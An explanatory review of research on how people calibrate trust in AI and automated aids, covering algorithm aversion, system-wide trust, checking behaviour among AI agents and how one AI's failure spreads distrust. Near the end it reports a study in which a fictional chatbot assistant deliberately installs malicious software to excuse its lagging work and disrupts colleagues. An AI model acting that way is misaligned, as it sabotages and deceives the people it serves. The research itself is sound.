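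Even with experience, people can misjudge which of a system's outputs are more reliable. At the end of an experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated how accurate an AI's recommendations of "over 21" and "under 21" had been. They thought the "over 21" recommendations were more accurate, putting them at between 65% and 71% and the "under 21" recommendations at about 60%. The true figures were 73% for "over 21" and 80% for "under 21".

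### Should a user start afresh with each task?

Biswas and colleagues also found that participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. In their view, a rational user would instead reset the estimate at each new task, because the same system's accuracy may vary greatly between tasks.

This premise is too strong, because resetting is right only if performance on one task does not predict performance on another, and participants had no reason to assume that about a single assistant. Suppose a user believes that, across AI systems, accuracy on two tasks has a correlation of 0.3 and varies about as much on each. If a system is 10 points better than average on the first task, the user should expect it to be 3 points better than average on the second. Participants did roughly this. They may have misjudged the correlation, and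 the researchers had set the three accuracy rates themselves, but carrying some belief over was reasonable given what participants knew.

How much participants carried over from one task to the next is also uncertain. Some people are more optimistic about AI on every task, so their estimates on successive tasks would agree even if they learned nothing in between. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over for a 10-point difference fell from 3 points to 0.4 and was no longer statistically significant. That method probably understates the carry-over, because having only two task changes per participant biases this kind of estimate downwards. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, because it depended on the random order of the tasks. By this measure, experience carried over weakly. Participants who came from the picture questions,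 where the AI was right 90% of the time, would begin the next task with estimates only about 5 points higher than those who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time.

Assuming that a system's abilities go together is harder to justify after seeing evidence that they don't. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people still expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated after observing such evidence, and that they never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. In Lee and See's terms, these people's trust lacked functional specificity.

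### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*, which reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen the model's forecasts beside the true results. Betting on the model was always the better choice, because people's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline rankings.

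Participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In one of the four experiments that tested this, the effect among those who had seen the model win was not statistically significant. Watching a human forecaster make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce the number who bet on the human.

The figures from the first study do not support the obvious explanation that the model's errors made people too pessimistic about it. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected 47% of the model's estimates to fall within five percentiles of the truth, while those who had watched only the model expected 28%. The true figure, judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, was about 18%. Watching the model had made participants' expectations more accurate, though still too high.

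Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts misjudged how they compared with the model. On average, they put the model at 37% and themselves at 32%, when the true figure for people was about 14%. Most bet on themselves despite the model's slightly higher average rating. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. Participants treated human judgement as the default and used the model only if they thought it was clearly better.

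One reason may be that people expect humans to improve. Participants in these studies rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether this belief affects trust. They told 200 people that either a psychologist or an algorithm had got 80% of personality assessments right. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the psychologist's ability to learn from mistakes at 5.77 and the algorithm's at 4.48. They also trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62).

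In another experiment, with 400 people, some participants saw a record that improved from 60% right over the first three months to 70% over the first six and 80% over the whole year. Trust in the algorithm was 5.00 with this record and 4.48 with a record showing only the 80% figure. Trust in the psychologist was about 4.97 either way. Reich and colleagues conclude that evidence of learning overcomes the aversion. The higher trust may also have a simpler explanation. If the workload was steady, an algorithm with the improving record was right about 90% of the time in the last six months, so it deserved more trust than one that was always right 80% of the time.

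The belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes is often correct about the version in use. Most models stay the same between updates, so a doctor's correction today usually won't stop a chatbot from making the same mistake with a colleague tomorrow. But an unchanged model won't necessarily repeat an error. In the Princeton tests, agents often failed a task on one attempt and completed it on another.

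### How slow learning can produce sharp reactions

Biswas and colleagues' finding that people learn at half speed is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people quickly give up on an algorithm, partly because the first study measured beliefs and the second measured a choice. A small change in belief can reverse a choice if it crosses a threshold. For example, if missing an error is four times as bad as doing a check, accepting output unchecked makes sense only when expected accuracy is above 75%. The doctor who expects 80% accuracy, with a belief worth ten cases, should lower that estimate to 73% after one error and so switch from checking nothing to checking everything. A half-speed learner would fall only to 76% after the first error but would reach 73% after a second, and would then switch just as abruptly.

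*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes two explanations for slow learning. People may give every result less weight than it deserves, or they may keep their estimate unchanged until the evidence warrants a large enough change. Suppose the doctor ignores any change smaller than five points. A first success, which warrants a rise of two points, would leave the doctor's estimate unchanged, but a first error, which warrants a fall of seven, would lower it by the full seven. Averaged over many results, this doctor would appear to learn slowly but react sharply to errors.

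However, people sometimes learn more from an AI's right answers than from its wrong ones. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with AIs whose stated confidence was misleading in different ways. With an overconfident AI, their general level of trust changed faster after wrong answers than after right ones (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). In another condition, it changed faster after right answers. *Learning to Trust* attributes this difference to people paying most attention to the results that are most informative about the AI they are working with.

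This does not justify the bets that Dietvorst and colleagues recorded. However sensibly the participants revised their view of the model, many bet on the worse forecaster after seeing the model outperform it.

### When an error comes and how serious it is

The Beta-Binomial model gives every error the same weight, regardless of its severity or timing, but people do not. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI that sorted 14 images. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. For most of them, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about a harmless image. The mistake was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

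Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting.

It is reasonable for people to respond to how serious an error is. A serious error is evidence of how much harm a system's errors can do, though not that they are more frequent, and the more harm they can do, the more accurate the system must be before its user can stop checking. Responding to when the error occurred is harder to justify, because everyone who saw a mistake saw the same record, 13 right out of 14. A late error would deserve more weight if the system's reliability might be changing, for instance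 after an update, but a single error is very little evidence of that. If the timing effect holds outside the laboratory, a doctor's opinion of a tool could depend on whether its one bad reading came at the start or end of a shift.

These results are suggestive at best. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no error, the effects of severity and timing each remained just significant, but the combined effect of a serious error at the end was no longer significant. The researchers also tested only false alarms, and people may react differently when an AI misses a real threat.

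### Judging an AI by what people find difficult

Users also consider which task the system failed. This is sensible when judging people. Suppose a teacher has only one test answer from a student who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The figures below are invented.

| Result | Chance for a strong student | Chance for a weak student | Probability that this student is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
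| Fails an easy question | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Fails a hard question | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Passes an easy question | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Passes a hard question | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Failing an easy question is strong evidence of low ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Passing an easy question or failing a hard one is weaker evidence. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue that people reason about AI in the same way, by assuming that what is hard for a person is hard for a machine. They call this human projection.

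To test it, they needed tasks on which that assumption was false. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics questions, and it answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a question did not correlate with how many people got it right, and it got about a fifth of the easiest questions wrong and about a fifth of the hardest. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right, which was too high, and 65% of the hardest, which was too low.

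Dreyfuss and Raux then showed participants one of ChatGPT's results and asked them to revise a prediction about a different, hard question. For every 10-point increase in the percentage of people who fail the question shown, a success raised expectations by a further 1.6 points, and a failure lowered them by 0.8 points less. Success on a question that 87% of people fail would therefore raise expectations about 13 points more than success on one that 7% fail. Since ChatGPT did equally well on both kinds of question, the two successes should have raised expectations equally.

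More experience did not fully correct the error. In a further experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while people were right 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use people for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Participants who saw that the AI was far better at hard tasks apparently inferred that it was better at easy ones too.

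Projection can also make people reject a good system because its mistakes look strange. Parents had rated a large majority of answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, as very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expectant parents real errors by Dewey. They paired errors that other parents had rated equally useless, but only one error in each pair was a misunderstanding a person might make. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for instance, an answer about where to install one would be an understandable error, while an answer about baby food would be an odd one. The odd errors lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's performance 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of participants who had seen odd errors asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones.

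ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, so its score doesn't indicate how current products perform. Projection would also work better for a system whose accuracy falls as tasks get harder for people. The risk remains wherever a system's abilities are uneven in ways that human difficulty doesn't predict. The model in Ahuja's tests, for example, was accurate overall but usually failed at reconciling accounts, which is routine work for a bookkeeper. A user who had seen it handle the other documents well would have little reason to check its reconciliations before its other work, while someone who saw the reconciliation errors first might stop using the model for the tasks it did well.

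## Trust in several automated aids used together

People who work with several automated aids have to learn how reliable each one is, and one aid's mistakes can change how much they trust the others. Psychologists first studied this with aids that monitored gauges, ran factory equipment or flew drones, so most of the evidence concerns automation much simpler than a chatbot. The aids in these experiments usually work side by side on one job. How one AI's failure affects opinions of AI in general is a separate question.

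### Two strategies and what they predict

A user with component-specific trust judges each aid by its own record, so when one aid begins to fail, the user loses trust only in that aid. A user with system-wide trust treats the aids as one unit, so trust in all of them moves together and falls when any one begins to fail. The pull-down effect is the loss of trust in a reliable aid caused by an unreliable one used alongside it.

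Many users probably fall somewhere in between, and a simple formula covers the whole range:

trust in an aid = (1 − k) × its own record + k × the average record of all the aids.

Purely component-specific trust has k = 0, and purely system-wide trust has k = 1. The table shows how a user with k = 1 would misjudge the aids if one were right 70% of the time and the others were always right.

| Number of aids | Trust in every aid | Reliable aids: trust too low by | Unreliable aid: trust too high by |
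|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

If people trusted each aid according to the group's average reliability, adding good aids would reduce how much a bad aid lowers trust in the others, but it would also increase over-trust in the bad aid. Researchers have focused on the lowered trust in good aids. In high-stakes work, over-trust in the bad aid is probably more dangerous, because it leads people to accept wrong output.

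Component-specific trust is usually the better strategy, but not always. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) gives the example of a processing plant that is safe only when every subsystem works. An operator there may be right to stop using all of them as soon as one becomes unreliable.

### From two gauges to eight

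In the earliest experiments, people's trust was specific to each component. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people operate a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which could run automatically or be controlled by hand. One occasionally failed while the other two performed perfectly. According to the review by Lopez and colleagues, trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

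Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants merged their experience of both aids into a single impression of how reliable the whole system was, instead of evaluating each aid independently.

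Winter, Rice and Reid report in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* that the aids in this work were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition, and that participants were free to follow or ignore them. They caution that the sample was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. The tracking task may also be a problem, because people who are busy steering may remember that "the aids" made a mistake without remembering which one.

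Later experiments addressed some of these objections. In *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable, and tested whether information and feedback about the aids would help. Both improved overall performance, but participants' rates of agreement with each aid showed that they still followed a largely system-wide strategy.

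An earlier four-gauge experiment, from 2010, had no tracking task, so participants only had to watch the gauges. The unreliable aid's errors were all misses, in which it stayed silent during a real failure. Winter and colleagues report that the pull-down appeared even when participants had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability. This is the best evidence that ignorance of the aids' records does not fully explain the effect. If it holds for AI products, publishing accuracy figures would help users but not be enough to make them treat each product separately.

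In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) had participants monitor eight gauges, each with an automated aid. The first gauge's aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The unreliable aid either raised false alarms or missed real failures. Both kinds of error made participants depend less on the seven perfect aids, and false alarms had the larger effect. A journal article on the same design, *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), used a larger sample than the earlier gauge experiments, though again from a single university.

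These experiments measured compliance, which is how far people act on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which here means how far they depend on the aid while it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* attributes the distinction to Meyer. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread more distrust than misses did on both measures, although false alarms might be expected to damage only compliance and misses only reliance. The reason may be that false alarms are easier to notice. A false alarm sends the user to a gauge that turns out to be normal, whereas a user who trusts a silent aid may never notice what it missed.

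The eight-gauge result also casts some doubt on simple averaging. If users averaged, one bad aid among eight would lower their trust in the rest by less than 4 points, which would be hard to detect. The researchers did detect a drop, so people may give a faulty aid more weight than its share of the system.

### Passengers, drivers and drone operators

Winter and colleagues tested whether passengers react the same way operators do. They asked 98 people from European countries to imagine a four-hour flight. One group read that the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the pilot explained that the automation controlling them had failed. The other group read about the same flight without the failure. Everyone then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screen at their seat, on a scale from −3 to +3.

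Trust was lower in the group that read about the failure, and in most cases trust in the other four devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. The difference between devices in how much trust fell was just short of statistical significance (p = .066).

Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, repeated the study with 94 Americans. They then gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Distrust spread in both cases. In the second, it spread from the fuel light to the cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes. But this time the size of the loss differed clearly between devices, so participants did not treat them all as one unit. In the formula, k was above 0 but below 1.

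Rice and colleagues also tested whether a dozen characteristics, including age, income, education and fear of flying, predicted how much trust people in the airline study lost in the devices that had not failed. Only how negatively people felt when automation fails did. It explained 21% of the variation in the airline study and 18% in the car study. This is not very informative, since a person who dislikes automation failures will naturally react badly to one. The other characteristics may still matter, because only about 50 people in the airline study read about the failure, too few to test a dozen predictors well.

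Unlike in the gauge experiments, participants in both sets of surveys had no record for any of the devices. A passenger who knows nothing else about the landing gear may reasonably treat a fault in the masks as slight evidence of poor maintenance throughout the aircraft, although Winter and colleagues call it "to some extent, illogical" to assume that a failed component is related to the others. The surveys therefore measure how much one device's failure lowers trust in the others when people have no other information. They don't show that people ignore a good record, as participants in the gauge experiments seem to have done.

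Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, examined behaviour as well as trust. Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing an automated aid for avoiding collisions. Jackson varied drone reliability (60% or 90%) and the type of error (false alarms or misses). A low-reliability drone made participants trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. The pull-down effect can therefore lead people to lose some of the benefit of a good aid.

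### A smart home in which trust rose

Lopez and colleagues got a different result with an easier task. They asked 82 students to use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, students could move a slider themselves or leave the job to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, each with its own name and voice.

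The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, its reliability fell to 60% in the living room but stayed at 100% in the other three rooms. Students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage. In the table, the figures for the other three rooms are averages.

| | One voice, first stage | One voice, second stage | Four voices, first stage | Four voices, second stage |
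|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living room | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in other rooms | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use in other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, students lost trust in the living room, but their trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, they lost about as much trust in the living room but gained 19 points of trust in the other rooms. Researchers call this effect contrast, meaning that a good aid looks better beside a bad one. It is the reverse of a pull-down.

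Lopez and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of system-wide trust, because the three rooms' reliability had not changed but students' trust in them had. They also consider a simpler explanation, that students were learning how reliable those rooms were. Trust had averaged only about 46 after a perfect first stage, perhaps because students had left each room to the automation only about four times. Many more successes followed, which should have increased students' trust in those rooms.

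The simpler explanation is at least as plausible. It implies that the students with one voice were learning as they should, while those with four voices had poorly calibrated trust, since they still gave a rating of only 42 to rooms that had never failed. People can therefore judge each system separately but inaccurately. The experiment had no control group whose rooms all stayed perfect for 60 rounds, which could have settled the matter.

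The number of voices had no statistically significant effect on behaviour. Across both groups, students used the automation less in the living room and more in the other rooms during the second stage. The averages suggest that the increase in the other rooms came entirely from the group with one voice. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because each group had only 41 students and their behaviour varied widely. The experiment therefore does not establish that the number of voices affects only what people say about their trust.

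### Fighter pilots who kept their aircraft apart

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested for the pull-down effect among experienced operators, in an experiment described in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024). Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots sat in a realistic cockpit simulator and supervised four uncrewed aircraft in each of six missions. Every aircraft performed perfectly in two missions, and one aircraft made an error in each of the other four. At the end of each mission, the pilots chose one aircraft to attack a ground target.

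The faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, but it required significantly more mental effort than the reliable ones. Lyons told Dolan that the team found no evidence that a bad experience with one technology worsens people's opinions of similar ones. He added that this was one study with "a pretty small sample size" and that others needed to replicate it.

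The small sample is a serious problem. In a simple comparison of 13 people under two conditions, a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten. The study did find a significant difference in workload, so a very large pull-down is unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

If the result is real, expertise may explain it. Pilots have long practice at watching several aircraft at once, while most participants in the gauge experiments were students new to the system. The researchers did not test novices in the same simulator, so they can't separate the effect of expertise from that of the setting. A realistic mission could help or hinder participants, because it offers more cues for telling the aircraft apart but also more to attend to.

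The task may also have prevented a pull-down. Mator and Piper's presentation of the experiment's design, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, explains that the faulty aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the error before a controller told them about it over the headset. After each mission, they answered a questionnaire about which aircraft, if any, had made an error. The procedure therefore kept drawing their attention to the individual aircraft at fault. The failure was also mild compared with an aid being wrong 30% of the time. These features explain the result at least as well as expertise does. To find out which matters, researchers would have to test students in the simulator and pilots on the gauges.

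### What helps people keep systems apart

A heavy workload probably makes system-wide trust more likely. Lopez and colleagues note that the studies that found it often imposed time limits, a difficult main task or a second task, all of which leave people little freedom to decide how to use each aid. The students in their own study worked at their own pace and could easily have set the lights without help. But workload can't be the whole explanation, because the pull-down appeared in the four-gauge experiment, which had no second task, and did not appear among pilots who had a demanding job to do.

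Feedback only partly helps people judge each aid separately. Lopez and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Walliser, de Visser and Shaw gave participants feedback on every component's performance. Participants no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still reduced their trust in the reliable ones. This fits the results from the four gauges. Feedback may work better when it arrives immediately and identifies the aid at fault, as it did for the pilots, though no experiment here compared kinds of feedback directly.

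The evidence on visible identity is mixed. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, half the participants worked with four identical-looking drones and half with four that differed in colour, size and wing shape. Both groups showed system-wide trust. In the pilot experiment, some missions used two types of aircraft, "SNAKE" and "LION", with suggested differences in capability. This made no significant difference either, but the pilots already judged each aircraft separately, which left little to improve. Only the four voices in the smart home had a clear effect. Lopez and colleagues suggest that participants in the 2018 study noticed the differences but still thought of each drone as "just another UAV", while a separate name and voice made each assistant seem a distinct agent.

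Trust in an aid can also depend on what people believe it is. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, had people work with two teammates in a simulated search of an office building. Some believed the teammates were two humans, others two similar robots, and others two different robots. Participants adjusted to each teammate's actual reliability, but the reliability of one teammate biased their judgement of the other. The strength and direction of this bias depended on what they believed the teammates were.

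Ross also found that after a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human than with a robot that had made the same error. Algorithm aversion would predict the opposite, so the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues are not a safe guide to how people treat machines they work beside.

Length of experience may matter as much as expertise. Lopez and colleagues identify only three studies of trust in several aids that ran over multiple days, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan. All three are among the few that found component-specific trust. In most of the others, participants had less than an hour with the system, which is little time to learn how reliable each aid is. When Lopez and colleagues wrote, nobody had directly tested whether people begin with one opinion of the whole system and form separate opinions of each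 aid as they gain experience. The longer studies also differed from the shorter ones in other ways.

People also differ in how one agent affects their trust in another, and averages hide these differences. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Chung and Yang in which participants evaluated one agent in the presence of another. Some participants showed assimilation, in which trust in one agent moves towards trust in the other. Fewer showed contrast, in which it moves away, and others showed no bias.

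This variety could explain some of the conflict between studies. Suppose a faulty aid leads five people in ten to lower their trust in a good one by 10 points, leads two to raise it by 10, and does not affect the other three. Average trust falls by only 3 points, which a small study would probably miss, although seven of the ten people have misjudged the good aid. A slightly different mix of people could produce no average change, or a rise.

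Distrust can also spread between people. Duan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 40 participants flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. They worked in pairs of linked teams, each with two humans and one AI. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within teams and between them. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it. Opinions that passed between teams were more vulnerable to word-of-mouth distrust. Participants also favoured their own team when deciding whom to trust. The experiment had only ten pairs of teams, so the comparisons between teams are tentative. Still, the result suggests that a doctor could come to distrust a tool because of a colleague's complaint, without having seen it fail.

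### AI agents that check their teammates

AI agents now work in teams too, and each agent must decide how much of the others' work to check. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a game in which four agents try to escape by submitting a four-part password. Each agent knows one part and can pay a coin to check another agent's part by working it out itself. A correct password frees everyone still in the game, while a wrong one eliminates the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password in a round, the game eliminates one agent at random, so agents that keep checking risk elimination as well as spending coins.

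Three of the agents ran on the model that Chen was testing. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Chen tested six models and compared each with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. If the version with memory checked less, Chen counted the difference as trust. This defines trust only as behaviour, not as something the models believe.

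When D was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, dropped from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. The two smaller models changed much less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped only from 6.2 to 5.7.

In another condition, D gave one wrong answer in the first game and was right from then on. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then singled out D. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D with memory and 7% without it, while Gemini aimed 28% with memory and 3% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory. Chen concludes that the two Claude models responded to the failure by re-checking the whole team.

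However, shares can mislead when the total number of checks also changes. A pull-down would mean more checks on the reliable teammates than in teams where D never failed. The table gives approximate checks per game, which are each model's average number of checks multiplied by the share aimed at D.

| Model | Checks on D: never failed | Checks on D: failed once | Checks on others: D never failed | Checks on others: D failed once |
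|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

On these figures, only GPT-5.1 concentrated most of its extra checking on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro singled out D but also checked the other teammates about three times as often, a bigger increase than Opus's. Sonnet's checking hardly changed after a single early failure, but it rose from 2.2 to 2.9 checks per game when D failed twice after three good games. The division between models that check one teammate more and models that check the whole team more is therefore less clear than the shares suggest.

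Checking several teammates after a failure may also be sensible in this game. The agents never see D's answer, so they can only infer an error from a disagreement or a wrong password. A wrong password shows that at least one of its parts was wrong, but not which one. The fighter pilots, by contrast, could see which aircraft had lagged behind.

The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in two consecutive games, Sonnet directed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart. The figures for Opus were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models keep a compressed story about each teammate, and that two failures in a row fit the story that D is unreliable better than two scattered ones do.

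The results come from simple arithmetic puzzles, with only five runs per model when D was always right and ten for each pattern of failures. The scores also depend on the game's particular costs, under which GPT-5.1 earned the most in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking its teammates more than five times a game even when D was always right, earned the least. When D sometimes failed, 99% of Gemini's eliminations came from rounds where no agent submitted a password.

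## How one AI's failure lowers trust in other AIs

People often hear about an AI failure at another hospital or in another country, and may then doubt systems they have never used. The operators in the gauge experiments had at least seen each aid at work, but someone who reads that an algorithm has failed usually knows nothing about the next one except that it is also an algorithm. Algorithmic transference is the finding that people generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they do one person's failure to other people. Moral spillover is a related effect, in which one agent's wrongdoing changes people's moral opinion of its whole group.

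### News stories about a failed algorithm

Most of the evidence for algorithmic transference comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In a typical experiment, everyone read about a mistake in a public service, often in a passage adapted from a real news story. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and the other half read the same passage with a person in its place. One passage described an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state had it recalculated. Participants then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), whether another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations in the same job in Kentucky.

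| Task | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | Online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.48 |
| Social security payments | Representative US sample | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.51 |
| Benefit fraud checks | Technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.52 |
| Unemployment benefits | Online sample | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.67 |
| Consumer complaints | Online sample | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.92 |
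| Aid for poor families | Parents | 5.24 | 4.24 | 1.00 |

In the first three experiments, the gap was about half a point, or a third of a standard deviation. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The effect was consistent but modest, and it was no smaller among people who worked or had trained in computing.

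Longoni and colleagues think the gap exists because algorithms seem more alike than people do. Social psychologists have found that people see groups they don't belong to as more uniform than their own. When the researchers asked 300 people how far various agents belonged to the same group as themselves, the average rating was 5.34 out of 7 for people and 1.86 for algorithms. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants rated algorithms that do such work as more alike (5.60) than people who do it (4.46). This difference in perceived similarity accounted statistically for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap, and the remainder was not significantly different from zero. However, participants rated similarity after predicting whether the next algorithm would fail, so some may have called algorithms alike to be consistent with their prediction.

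Participants who scored high on a 16-question test on AI and algorithms generalised about as much as those who scored low. The test did not cover everyday knowledge of products such as Alexa and Siri. A person also could not work out from general knowledge of algorithms whether two states had bought their software from the same supplier.

In another experiment, some participants read that states use different contractors to train their algorithms, which therefore have very little in common. They rated the next algorithm 4.64, compared with 5.28 among participants who had not read this. The gap between ratings for an algorithm and a person fell from 0.89 to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. This is the best evidence for the researchers' explanation, because they changed how similar the algorithms seemed instead of only measuring it. But the text participants read also said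 that it would be hard to group these algorithms together, which comes close to telling them how to answer. A simple label naming the supplier might have less effect.

The gap was also larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology. It was not statistically significant for those who scored below about 3.2 on a five-point discomfort scale, where the average was 3.4.

### The missing comparison

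None of the 13 experiments included a group that read about no failure, so we can't tell from the published ratings how much of the gap comes from the news. If participants would have rated Kentucky's algorithm at 5.32 and its human official at 4.84 without reading about Arkansas, the story had no effect and they were already more pessimistic about algorithms. If they would have rated both at 4, the story raised the rating by 1.32 points for the algorithm and 0.84 for the official.

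The experiment with the note about contractors partly answers this objection. If the gap came from general pessimism about algorithms, it should have remained after people were told that the algorithms differed, but most of it disappeared. The note lowered the rating for the next algorithm by 0.64 points. If it did so only by making the algorithms seem less alike, at least 0.64 points of the original rating came from treating one algorithm's failure as evidence about another.

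According to the paper's subtitle, people "overgeneralize" AI failures. The experiments show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but they have no benchmark for how much one failure should change someone's opinion of another system. The right amount depends on how often AI systems fail together, which the next section covers.

### A chatbot that sabotaged its colleagues

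In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and disrupted everyone's work. In the control version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law.

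In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows average ratings of the group the assistant belonged to, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher numbers mean more expected wrongdoing.

| Group | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
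| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputations of both AIs and humans, with no statistically significant difference in the amount of damage. In the second, it damaged the reputation of AIs but had no detectable effect on that of humans, which Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

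Unlike in the first experiment, the assistant in the second had a name, the group was much wider, and every participant rated both humans and AIs. The researchers can't say which change mattered. The wider group is a likely cause, because one bad assistant is very weak evidence about humanity.

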